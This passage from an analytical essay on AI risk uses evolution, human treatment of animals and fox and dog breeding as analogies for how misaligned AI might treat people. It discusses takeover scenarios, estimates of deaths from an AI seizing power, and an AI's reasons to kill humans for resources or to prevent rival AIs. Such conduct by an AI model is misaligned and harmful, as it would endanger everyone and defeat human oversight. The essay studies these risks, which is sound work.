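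Soares's argument could still hold without the claim about incoherence. He says in passing that an AI would not particularly care even if human goals were clear. But that is the conclusion under dispute, and people's indifference to evolution, which has no feelings, does not establish it.

### Disappointing a parent and neglecting one

A creature can reject its maker's goals and still care about its maker's welfare, as some grown children do. A father spends thirty years building a plumbing business and hopes that his daughter will run it. She disappoints him by becoming a teacher, but she visits every week and arranges his care when he falls ill. Her brother serves their father's goal by taking over the firm and doubling its profits, but he stops answering their father's calls.

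| | Gives weight to the father's welfare | Gives it no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts his goal | Runs the firm and looks after him | Runs the firm and ignores him |
| Refuses his goal | Teaches and looks after him | Teaches and ignores him |

People refused evolution's "goal", but they could not look after evolution or neglect it, because it has no welfare. Anyone who uses the human case to predict how an AI would treat people is trying to infer whether the AI would look after them from whether it accepts their goal.

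Frustrating someone's goals can also harm their welfare. The father's disappointment is painful, and the maker is miserable because people refused to do what she wanted. A child who cares about a parent will take such pain into account without treating it as decisive. Carlsmith describes being "nice" in roughly these terms. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want because they want it, so if someone does not want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it. He contrasts this with an agent that adopts everyone's preferences as its own, which would have to serve sadists too.

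Carlsmith imagines aliens who discover that they are about to create humans, and he thinks humans should try to be creatures those aliens would not fear. Humans would have to refrain from killing or enslaving the aliens, treat them with respect, and help them on the aliens' own terms when this took little effort. They could do all this without adopting the aliens' preferences.

He also discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens. Fridman wants the aliens' society to be very different, partly because they have something like factory farming, but he eventually agrees that he would not simply slaughter them to escape. He can reject their aims and still give weight to their lives. Yudkowsky attributes this to a niceness that he thinks is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that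 will not appear in AIs by default in any form people would like.

The distinction between goals and welfare separates two fears about AI that writers often combine. One is that an AI will kill people and take their property, and the other is that its values will shape the distant future instead of theirs. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect of people who spend their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours may find the hobby pointless, but ordinary liberal principles give the neighbours no right to stop it. An AI like that would refuse human goals without violating anyone's rights, though it could still worry people who expected most of the universe's resources to become paperclips. Carlsmith stresses that he does not expect misaligned AIs to behave like this sect.

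The comparison with children also has limits, and evolutionary biology explains some of them. In 1974 Robert Trivers showed that parents and offspring can have conflicting genetic interests even though they share half their genes. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her weaning a baby once further milk would cost the next baby more than it benefits this one. The baby carries all of its own genes but shares only half of them with a full sibling. If *b* is the benefit to the baby and *c* the cost to the sibling, then:

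- the mother's genes do better if she continues while *b* − *c* > 0
- the baby's genes do better if she continues while *b* − *c*/2 > 0

Suppose another month of milk would raise the baby's chance of survival by 4 percentage points and lower the next baby's by 6. The mother does better to stop, since 4 − 6 = −2. The baby does better if she continues, since its sibling's loss counts half as much for it, and 4 − 3 = 1. If the sibling's loss rises to 9 points, both do better if she stops, because the baby's result becomes 4 − 4.5 = −0.5.

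Trivers applied the same reasoning to upbringing. He predicted that parents will try to make a child more generous to its siblings than is in the child's genetic interest, and that selection will favour children who resist some of this influence. The theory doesn't require either side to be hostile or even to know that a conflict exists. Biologists have found the theory hard to connect with how families behave. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that it had provided few testable predictions, though he saw more promise in newer models of how such conflicts end.

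If the theory is broadly right, some resistance to being shaped by one's maker is normal, even between close relatives. But relatives also have reasons to limit the conflict. A baby that exhausts its mother loses its source of food and harms siblings who carry many of its genes. Attachment and long dependence also give most children feelings for their parents that last after they stop needing them. An AI shares no genes with its developers and may never form such an attachment. Some adult children exploit a frail parent, so even these ties can fail once the balance of power shifts, and a powerful AI could shift it much further.

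In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson uses the family comparison to argue that people should be less afraid of AIs. He argues that most human "genes" have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. On this broad definition of genes, AIs that inherit human tendencies can be descendants. He adds that natural selection favours instincts to support even strange descendants, so fighting them would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

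This is a weak reason for people who are indifferent to fitness. If they won't have a third child for the sake of natural selection, they are unlikely to welcome an AI for that reason. Affection for one's descendants may be a better reason, and pessimists can share it. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count themselves among those who would feel betrayed if humans made thinking, feeling machines and then enslaved them. But loving a child does not help a parent predict how the child will behave, since the father in the example loved both of his children.

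### What the comparison still supports

Human evolution remains evidence that a process can favour an objective without producing creatures that want it. Selection's lack of feelings doesn't change this result. A maker's feelings would affect her creatures' goals only if they led her to select more carefully, as a dog breeder can.

People's indifference to fitness can be strong evidence about whether an optimiser reliably gives creatures its objective as a goal. That indifference would be surprising if the optimiser were reliable and easy to explain if it were not. Suppose its probability is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 9 in favour of unreliability, as strong as the evidence from the ignored creature in the earlier example. The lesson is weaker for AI training, because selection could not direct anyone toward a concept that nobody had, but it still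 applies.

People also did not become loyal to fitness when they learned what selection had favoured. The biologists who read Hamilton's theory did not try to have as many children as they could. An AI might similarly understand exactly what its developers were training for and see no reason to want it. The developers' wishes could give it a reason, as the father's hopes gave his daughter one, but only if it already cared about the developers.

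The pessimists' best use of the human case doesn't depend on treating evolution as a stakeholder. Fitness was never about evolution's own welfare, but AI developers can train a system specifically to treat people well, and if the system ends up with a different goal, people bear the consequences directly. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly use the comparison this way, as when they warn in *A lot of people want kids* that AIs would invent a kind of birth control for friendliness. For example, an AI might learn to want messages of thanks. It would seem kind as long as it could get them only by helping people, but once it could write the messages itself, it would no longer need the people.

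That argument does not require AIs to be callous toward everyone who can suffer. It also does not settle how far an AI's goal would depart from friendliness, or whether the AI would still have some real concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that, if people built many AIs, a few might care about humans a little, but they think this would mostly go badly too. Even in the milder outcome they imagine, AIs use nearly all the resources in the universe for something pointless and keep a few humans on a small preserve.

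Carlsmith puts his hope in AIs that follow instructions, and he is less alarmed by strange drives than they are, especially in AIs of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later ones safe. The evolutionary case cannot settle this disagreement, because no one was trying to build a creature that follows instructions.

Optimists can still conclude that an AI that fails to acquire its training objective need not want that objective to fail, since selection missed its target without producing creatures that hated the target. This counts against the fear that an AI would oppose human welfare purely because its developers had wanted it to promote human welfare. It offers no reassurance about an AI that wants people's land or fears that they will shut it down. Better evidence about those dangers would come from cases where the weaker party can suffer and has something the stronger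 one wants, such as people's treatment of the animals they eat and displace.

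## How humans treat animals in their power

Animals are a closer parallel than natural selection to humans facing a powerful AI, because animals can suffer and often have something people want. Both comparisons involve the same agents, since the people who raise, hunt and protect animals also ignore their own fitness.

Most human treatment of animals falls under opposition, incidental harm, use or care. Use means keeping or killing an animal for its labour, meat or skin. Strictly speaking, the harm this does is also incidental, because a farmer wants the meat and not the death. But a cow that earns a farmer money is in a different position from a monkey whose forest he clears, so "incidental harm" here covers only animals that are in the way.

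### Horses after the motor vehicle

For a long time, better technology meant more work for horses. Nineteenth-century railways, for example, increased demand for horses to cart goods to and from stations. A paper from the Hoover Institution traces about 6,000 years of this history, in which horse numbers rose with technological progress and then collapsed. It warns that people could similarly benefit from AI at first and become obsolete later.

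Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page of their book's online supplement, that the number of horses fell by upwards of 80 per cent from a peak around 1910. American figures fit this, with horses and mules falling from roughly 26 million in about 1915 to roughly 3 million in 1960. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many working animals to slaughter. They had nothing against horses, but a farmer with a tractor had little reason to keep feeding them.

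American horse numbers later recovered to several million, largely because people enjoy riding. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a creature survives beside a stronger one only by being useful or loved. They add that the decline would have been steeper if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. That is probably true of people who like what a horse provides, but someone attached to a particular mare would not swap her for a better machine, so the kind of affection matters as well as the amount.

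### Wild mammals and the animals that replaced them

In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon did the work, reports that the total weight of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen by about 70 per cent, to 60 million tonnes. Over the same period, the weight of humans rose eightfold and that of domesticated animals fivefold. Wild mammals' share of the total fell from about half to roughly 5 per cent, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025).

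Estimates of wild mammals' total mass depend on how many there are, and researchers disagree about how to estimate that number. Greenspoon's group first estimated about 20 million tonnes for all wild land mammals. Critics used local population densities and arrived at 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues replied in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that the critics' method gives population sizes far above the scientific consensus. The dispute hardly affects the comparison with livestock, because even with 55 million tonnes on land, wild mammals would make up only about 8 per cent of the total.

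Estimates for the distant past are less certain. Our World in Data estimates that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85 per cent over the last 100,000 years. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty in such figures. The paper also suggests that large herbivores were once more common than people assume, in which case the true decline was steeper.

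Most of the recent loss of wildlife is incidental. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production occupies over a quarter of the world's land surface and that changes in land use are a main cause of the global decline in biodiversity. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* reports that pasture covers 70 per cent of the deforested area in the Amazon. Ranchers want grass for their cattle, and monkeys die when the trees they live in are cleared to grow it.

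Some of the loss comes from hunting for food. People in Central Africa ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, according to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*. That is more than half the estimated weight of all mammals in the region's forests in 2000. Hunting on this scale is probably unsustainable for the larger species. Many of the hunters have few other sources of meat or income.

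Human activity also helps a few species by accident. Scientific American reports that ten species account for around 40 per cent of the weight of all wild land mammals, and that four of them are deer. Wild boar have done well because people drove out the wolves that ate them.

A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought the book could not explain why humans keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. A reader replied under Transformer's *Book Review* that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of all primate species. Both have a point, because monkeys have survived, but mainly in places that people have not yet wanted for something else.

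### Farmed animals and extinctions

People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, the great majority of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. By one estimate, they also killed between 78 billion and 171 billion farmed fish in 2019. A chicken raised for meat typically lives about six weeks. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because they are useful to people, but this usefulness has done very little to improve their individual lives.

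Animals also stop being useful when something better replaces them. Soares expects cow numbers to "fall off a cliff" if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply. *Uncoupling Meat* cites studies in which this would free up to 99 per cent of the land now used to produce meat, and some of that land might return to wildlife. Many people who care about cattle would welcome the decline in their numbers, because fewer animals would live and die on farms.

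Extinctions mostly follow the same pattern of use and incidental harm. IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, reported in 2019 that human actions had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500. A few cases look more like hostility, including that of the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, but the Tasmanian farmers who demanded a bounty on it wanted to protect their sheep. They would presumably have left it alone if it had posed no threat to their flocks. Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines between 1888 and 1909, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936.

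Only a tiny part of the harm that humans do to animals comes from opposition in the strict sense. Some people torture animals because they enjoy the suffering, and crowds once paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear.

### Protection and its limits

By 2024, governments had given some form of legal protection to 17.6 per cent of the world's land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of the ocean. The Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conservation in 2019, or about 0.15 per cent of world output. Not all of this protection and spending is for the sake of animals. A protected forest also supplies clean water and attracts tourists, and some protected areas have little protection in practice.

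Welfare law is a clearer sign of care, because cattle and hens cannot vote or reward the people who protect them. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. The European Union banned barren battery cages for laying hens from 2012, and a British law of 2022 recognises octopuses and crabs as sentient. These laws usually fall well short of ending the use of animals. In the United States, the federal humane slaughter law does not cover chickens.

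| Record | Scale | Main attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Horses after the motor vehicle | Down by more than 80 per cent | Use that ended, then care for many of those left |
| Wild mammals since 1850 | Down by about 70 per cent by weight | Incidental harm, with some use |
| Farmed land animals | More than 80 billion killed a year | Use |
| Vertebrate species lost since 1500 | At least 680 | Incidental harm and use |
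| Protected land and inland waters | 17.6 per cent of the total | Care, mixed with human interests |
| Conservation spending | $124–143 billion in 2019 | Care, mixed with human interests |
| Welfare laws | Common, but with large exceptions | Care, where it does not cost too much |

Humans are rarely hostile to animals, so the optimist's description of human motives holds here too. It did not protect the animals.

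### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them, for two main reasons. The first is resources. Living things contain energy that an AI could burn to pursue its goals faster, and it could take that energy as well as the much larger supply in the Sun. Collecting the Sun's energy could also kill people indirectly, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors.

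Soares's second reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Horses never posed such a danger, so on this point people might fare worse than animals have.

Humans have not killed all the cows. Soares replies to this objection that people don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something they would like better. A sufficiently capable AI would know how to do this with a human body.

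Christiano's objection starts from how little an AI would give up by sparing people. He guesses that killing them would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month, and almost all of the universe would still be there. A very advanced civilisation would need almost no resources to guard against a rival AI.

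If the cost is that small, then even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh it. Suppose an AI is willing to spend a fraction *k* of its resources on letting people live as they wish, and doing so costs a fraction *c*. It spares them if:

*k* > *c*

With *k* at a millionth and *c* at a billionth, the AI would be willing to pay a thousand times the price.

The same inequality helps to explain how people treat animals. People spend roughly a thousandth of world output on conservation and around a hundredth, more than $1 trillion a year, on meat. They do care about animals, but most don't care enough to give up something they value as much as meat. The fate of farm animals is therefore a poor guide to how humans would be treated by an AI that would give up almost nothing by sparing them.

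Humans also neglect kindnesses that cost very little. Egg hatcheries kill billions of male chicks a year, because the males lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can now identify male eggs before they hatch, for roughly a cent or two per egg sold. Germany has banned the killing of chicks since 2022, but most countries still allow it. Hardly anyone asks shoppers to pay the extra cent, though many probably would.

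Soares replied that his post was about an AI with no concern for humans at all, so Christiano had changed the subject. He accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing everyone.

Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, most likely because of conflict. An AI fighting other AIs cannot accept a month's delay, and a fairly weak one might have to kill or threaten people to win. In the inequality, *c* is tiny for a civilisation that has already won but may be large for one that is still fighting.

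### The argument over tiny amounts of kindness

Christiano took up the question of *k* in the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He uses "kindness" for the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend far more than a millionth on this. By his arithmetic, a trillionth of human resources is about $100 a year, so a millionth is about $100 million. The RSPCA, a single British animal charity, spends more than that. His literal claim is clearly right, even allowing for how much of the money goes on pets.

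He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90 per cent confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that, so he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should explain why they expect AIs to be so different. He also expects AIs to have a messy collection of preferences, as humans do, and a mind with more preferences is more likely to have a kind one among them.

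Christiano considers several possible replies. One is that humans have singled out a trait because they happen to have it, since any species might think its peculiarities were common. This objection would be fair if people had noticed that they liked art and concluded that AIs would too. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare it, so humans did not pick the question to suit themselves.

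Another reply is that human kindness is a misfire of instincts for looking after babies and relatives. Christiano answers that training could misfire in the same direction, since developers reward AIs for pleasing people and for appearing kind. He finds it more persuasive to object that natural selection shaped humans while they were not very clever, and might have removed their kindness to outsiders if it had continued for longer once they were. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. But this continued training would remove kindness only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage during training.

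Soares replied that he doubts humans are kind in Christiano's sense, because they usually also want to improve the creatures they help. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish develop until they understood friendship, which he values more. An agent can therefore withhold even a millionth of its resources from what others want if it prefers a slightly different use for them.

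Christiano expects ordinary people helping a weaker species to ask its members whether they want the help, and to stop if the answer is no. Soares thinks this kind of respect is only one of many ways to care about another creature's preferences. The discussion did move him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with random drives would keep existing humans and alter them to its taste, rather than kill them as he had previously expected. He was willing to give this at least one chance in a thousand, but was not sure what his final view would be.

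One reader tested Christiano's claim against their own feelings about chickens. They loathe factory farming and would spend a large part of their money to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. A person can therefore care about living animals without wanting the species to continue. Farmers could stop breeding chickens without hurting any. As far as anyone knows, hens have no wishes about the future of chickens, whereas many people care deeply about the future of humanity. An AI with this reader's attitude might treat everyone alive today well but let them be the last generation.

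Another participant argued that an AI with some initial kindness would not let itself change in ways it could foresee leading to horrors. The reply was that the outcome might horrify humans but not the AI, which would judge it by its own standards. Similarly, people who reason their way to an extreme moral view are seldom appalled by it, though their friends may be.

Almost every number in this exchange is a guess. Nobody has measured an AI's kindness in Christiano's sense, and how much a future civilisation would lose by sparing humanity depends on how fast it could expand. The human figure is the most reliable, but it describes people who still depend on farms and forests, so it can't be used to predict what people would do with animals if they could remake them at will.

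### The many ways to care a little

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the reply about forms of caring by distinguishing two possibilities that people tend to confuse. An AI might have all human values at a low weight, in which case it would eventually spend something on them once its other desires were satisfied. Or it might have only some of those values, in which case it might never produce anything humans would want.

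The argument's main example is conservation. People who love nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, or mosquitoes that kill children, if they had the technology, because their other preferences modify their wish to preserve nature. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them first.

Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" would have to interpret the phrase. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions.

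The list shows that a small amount of care does not guarantee a good future. It is a weaker objection to Christiano's narrower claim about survival, because several of the imagined AIs leave people alive in bad conditions, and some of the failures come from giving people dangerous powers, which an AI could avoid by giving them nothing. Much of human care for wild animals is similarly limited. A nature reserve keeps farmers and hunters out but does not grant an elephant's wishes.

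### An attempt to put numbers on it

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power, a subject he calls very speculative. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone else would reward them for it. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were too impatient to wait a month or too busy competing with one another.

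| Cause | Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A desire to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

These add up to about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects around 35 per cent of people to die, which gives:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

So on average about half of the people alive would die. Very few of these deaths would result from opposition, much as in the record of how humans treat animals.

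A commenter who accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument thinks AIs are much less likely to have any motive to spare people. He imagines an AI that counts each human death as −1 and each star it can use as it likes as +1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad, by its values, as losing eight million stars, so it would leave people the Sun. But he thinks there is only about a 1 per cent chance that AIs which had seized power would care about people in this way. Greenblatt's result therefore depends largely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

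### Billions of people, one observation

As with indifference to fitness, shared ancestry means that eight billion people are far from eight billion separate tests of what an imperfect optimiser produces. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If *n* observations each have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

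*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, eight billion people are equivalent to 2 independent observations. With a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1. These correlations are invented, but any substantial correlation reduces the human population to a handful of independent observations at most.

People with much the same genes can treat animals very differently. Many people in India eat no meat, for example, while England allowed bear-baiting until 1835. But we cannot infer from these cultural differences how often a different process of selection or training would produce creatures capable of caring about animals in the first place.

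How much a single observation should count depends on how firmly someone held their earlier opinion. Suppose a person initially thinks that 1 per cent of optimisation processes produce slightly kind minds, and holds this view as firmly as if it rested on *m* earlier cases. After observing one kind species, the new estimate is:

(0.01*m* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

| Firmness of the earlier view (*m*) | Estimate after one kind species |
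|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |

Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares is about which row to use. Christiano thinks any prior opinion about the space of possible minds is poorly grounded, so he gives the human example a lot of weight. Soares thinks there are good reasons to expect human-style care to be a narrow target, so one example changes his view much less. Observing humans more closely will not settle this, because they would still be only one species.

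In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares acknowledges that care might be more common than he expects, because people can often detect those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse as a result. If so, other species that live by cooperation might also come to care sincerely about their partners. That would not explain why humans care at least a little about animals such as cows, which cannot expose pretenders, refuse to trade with them, or reward kindness.

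An AI would differ from even a second evolved species. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects historical comparisons that forecasters might use, but calls superhuman AI "in a real sense unprecedented". Developers train today's language models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, whereas no animal has trained people to be kind to it. Such training could make an AI kinder than humans' treatment of animals would suggest. But an AI that had learned kindness by imitating people would not be a second case independent of the human one.

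## Dogs and tame foxes

People have bred some animals to be friendly to humans. Breeders have interests, unlike the natural selection that shaped humans. For example, a breeder doesn't want to be bitten, and can choose to breed only from animals that don't bite.

### The Siberian fox experiment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, at an institute in Novosibirsk. Many domestic animals have floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, and he suspected that these traits had appeared because people chose the tamest animals to breed. To test this, he selected foxes only for tameness.

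His lead researcher, Lyudmila Trut, describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The researchers started with 30 males and 100 vixens, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, from the age of one month until six or seven months, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. The researchers then graded each fox at sexual maturity. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the years before Trut wrote, the researchers typically let only 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept contact with people brief, so that any tameness would come from breeding.

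In the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do, so the team added a higher class for them, the "domesticated elite". The 2 per cent figure below comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and the other figures come from Trut.

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
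| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30–35 | 70–80% |

The breeder's equation, *R* = *h*² × *S*, helps to explain this speed. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes defend themselves against an experimenter. Breeding from the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females would make the average parent about 1.73 standard deviations tamer than its generation. The change per generation is then:

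*R* = 0.35 × 1.73 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

If selection had been this strict from the start and heritability had stayed constant, after three generations the average fox would have been tamer than about 96 per cent of the founders.

The foxes' bodies changed as well as their behaviour. After 12 generations, their blood levels of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, were little more than half those of a control group, and by generations 28 to 30 they had halved again. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the tame pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a small comparison with ordinary Finnish farm foxes. Foxes from a line selected for tameness were more willing to eat near a person and had less of the stress hormone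 cortisol both before and after handling. These results suggest that selection reduced the foxes' fear itself, not just the outward signs of it.

However, the foxes' friendliness toward people did not always extend to other foxes. Pups tested in groups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The breeders had selected for friendliness toward people, and their tests did not measure friendliness toward other foxes.

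### The line bred for aggression

Fur farms usually get rid of very aggressive foxes, so in 1970 the institute began a second line to preserve aggression for research. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015), the researchers chose breeding animals by how far away a person was when the fox turned hostile and by how intense its response was. Foxes from this line avoid people and attack when approached. By 2015 the aggressive line had about 150 breeding animals and the tame line had about 300.

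To test whether pups learned their attitude from their mothers, researchers gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between vixens. According to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*, these experiments and cross-breeding showed that both kinds of behaviour have a genetic basis.

The aggressive line is a counterexample to the idea that selection by an outside party produces only friendliness or indifference, but it doesn't show that the foxes are opposed to people in the strict sense. Farm foxes are often aggressive because they are frightened, and a frightened fox may bite to make a hand go away without wanting the person to suffer, though the bite does the same harm either way. The University of Illinois describes the line as preserving wild behaviour, so breeders may have strengthened an existing response more than they created a new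 one.

### How tame the founders already were

Trut acknowledged that farming had already made the founders of Belyaev's fox experiment tamer than their wild relatives. Popular accounts often say instead that Belyaev turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. Dugatkin (2018), writing after Trut, says in *The silver fox domestication experiment* that the work started from "what amounted to a population of wild foxes".

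*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders further back, to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Farmers there had been breeding foxes since the 1880s, and in 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Photographs from 1922 show him feeding his foxes and holding one in his arms. Mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes indicated that all of them had Canadian ancestors.

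Most of the physical traits that Belyaev linked to tameness, such as white patches, had also appeared in foxes in Canada before his experiment. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamest foxes in the tame line were the most likely to have these traits. In a small population, such traits can become more common by chance. Lord and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not support the "domestication syndrome", the theory that selecting for tameness also produces a set of physical changes.

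Other researchers defended parts of the theory. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) argues that Lord and colleagues used criteria that were too strict and that a small core of shared traits exists, though it agrees there is little evidence that the same genes cause both tameness and the other traits. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also objected to Lord and colleagues' evaluation. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, called the theory an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* has since proposed a different cause for the physical changes.

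Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit different social behaviour, which is the result that matters for comparisons with AI. But their criticism changes how that result should be read. Belyaev's team could work quickly because friendly foxes already existed and only had to become more common. A breeder needs some animals that are at least slightly friendly to begin with. When the institute tried river otters caught in the wild, only 8 of 50 contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues report that the project was discontinued.

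### Attachment and bites in dogs

Dogs have lived with people for well over ten thousand years. In 1998 József Topál and colleagues tested 51 dogs with a procedure psychologists use on infants, in which the owner and a stranger take turns leaving an unfamiliar room. The dogs explored and played more when their owner was present, much as a toddler does with a parent. Some of this capacity may be older than domestication, since a Swedish team reported in 2022 that hand-reared wolves also distinguished a familiar person from a stranger in such a test.

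A dog can be attached to a person without being concerned for that person's welfare. In an experiment published in 2020, Joshua Van Bourg and colleagues shut owners in a large box that a dog could open. When the owners cried for help, 20 of 60 dogs let them out. When the owners calmly read aloud, 16 did. Many dogs may not have understood how to open the box, since only 19 opened it to get food. But the small difference between 20 and 16 suggests that much of the dogs' motive was to be with their owners. Wanting company is a proxy goal, and it usually serves people well because a dog can get human company only from a human.

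Dogs also bite. A survey from the early 2000s suggested that they bite about 4.5 million Americans a year, and that nearly 900,000 of those people need medical care. With roughly 70 million dogs in the country, that is about one medically treated bite a year for every 80 dogs. Dogs killed 468 people in the United States between 2011 and 2021, or about 43 a year. Many dogs are strong enough to kill a person, but fewer than one in a million does so in a given year.

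Breeding only partly explains this low rate. Owners also train their dogs, keep them on leads and put down many that attack people. Bites often come from dogs that are frightened, in pain or guarding food, and very few seem to involve a lasting wish to hurt people.

### Breeding as a comparison for AI training

Christiano thinks natural selection is a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape what they train. In a 2022 post on where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky, he proposed animal breeding as a better analogy. He imagined breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), and thought they would quite likely be both "up through the current distribution of human behavior", meaning roughly the range of abilities and conduct found among people today.

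If the smartest of the people who were still friendly ran the process carefully, he thought this could plausibly last until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive. Each generation of overseers would then have to judge people only somewhat cleverer than themselves. He did not claim that the friendliness would last at every level of ability, and he called his conclusion "much more tentative" than the one Yudkowsky draws from evolution.

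The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that a breeder controls an animal's surroundings as well as its mating. Developers similarly choose the text a language model learns from and the tasks it practises. Human Progress also prefers domestication as a model, but notes that the market acts on AI systems more like natural selection, weeding out the unsuccessful ones. *The Selfish Machine* traces vices such as selfishness and a hunger for dominance to ruthless competition, so although a breeder can select against these vices, competition between companies might favour some of them again.

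The tame foxes support Christiano's argument about friendliness more than his argument about corrigibility. Trut and others raised several of them as pets and found them "as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats". Belyaev had selected foxes for seeking human contact and did not test them for obedience. A breeder who wants both friendliness and corrigibility probably has to select for both.

### Objections to the breeding argument

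Yudkowsky called Christiano's post as a whole a solid contribution, but neither he nor Soares seems to have directly answered the point about breeding. After their book came out, a critic complained in a forum discussion that it did not address the objection. A MIRI staff member offered his own answer, which he said neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen.

His example is the tiger's orange coat. Deer cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection hid tigers from deer but left them bright orange to human eyes. He expects training to shape an AI in the same way along the dimensions that developers test, while the AI could turn out strange along those they don't. Breeders who selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces unintentionally gave them breathing problems too. Dogs started out as a familiar kind of animal that breeding could change only so far, whereas a new AI has no such starting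 point.

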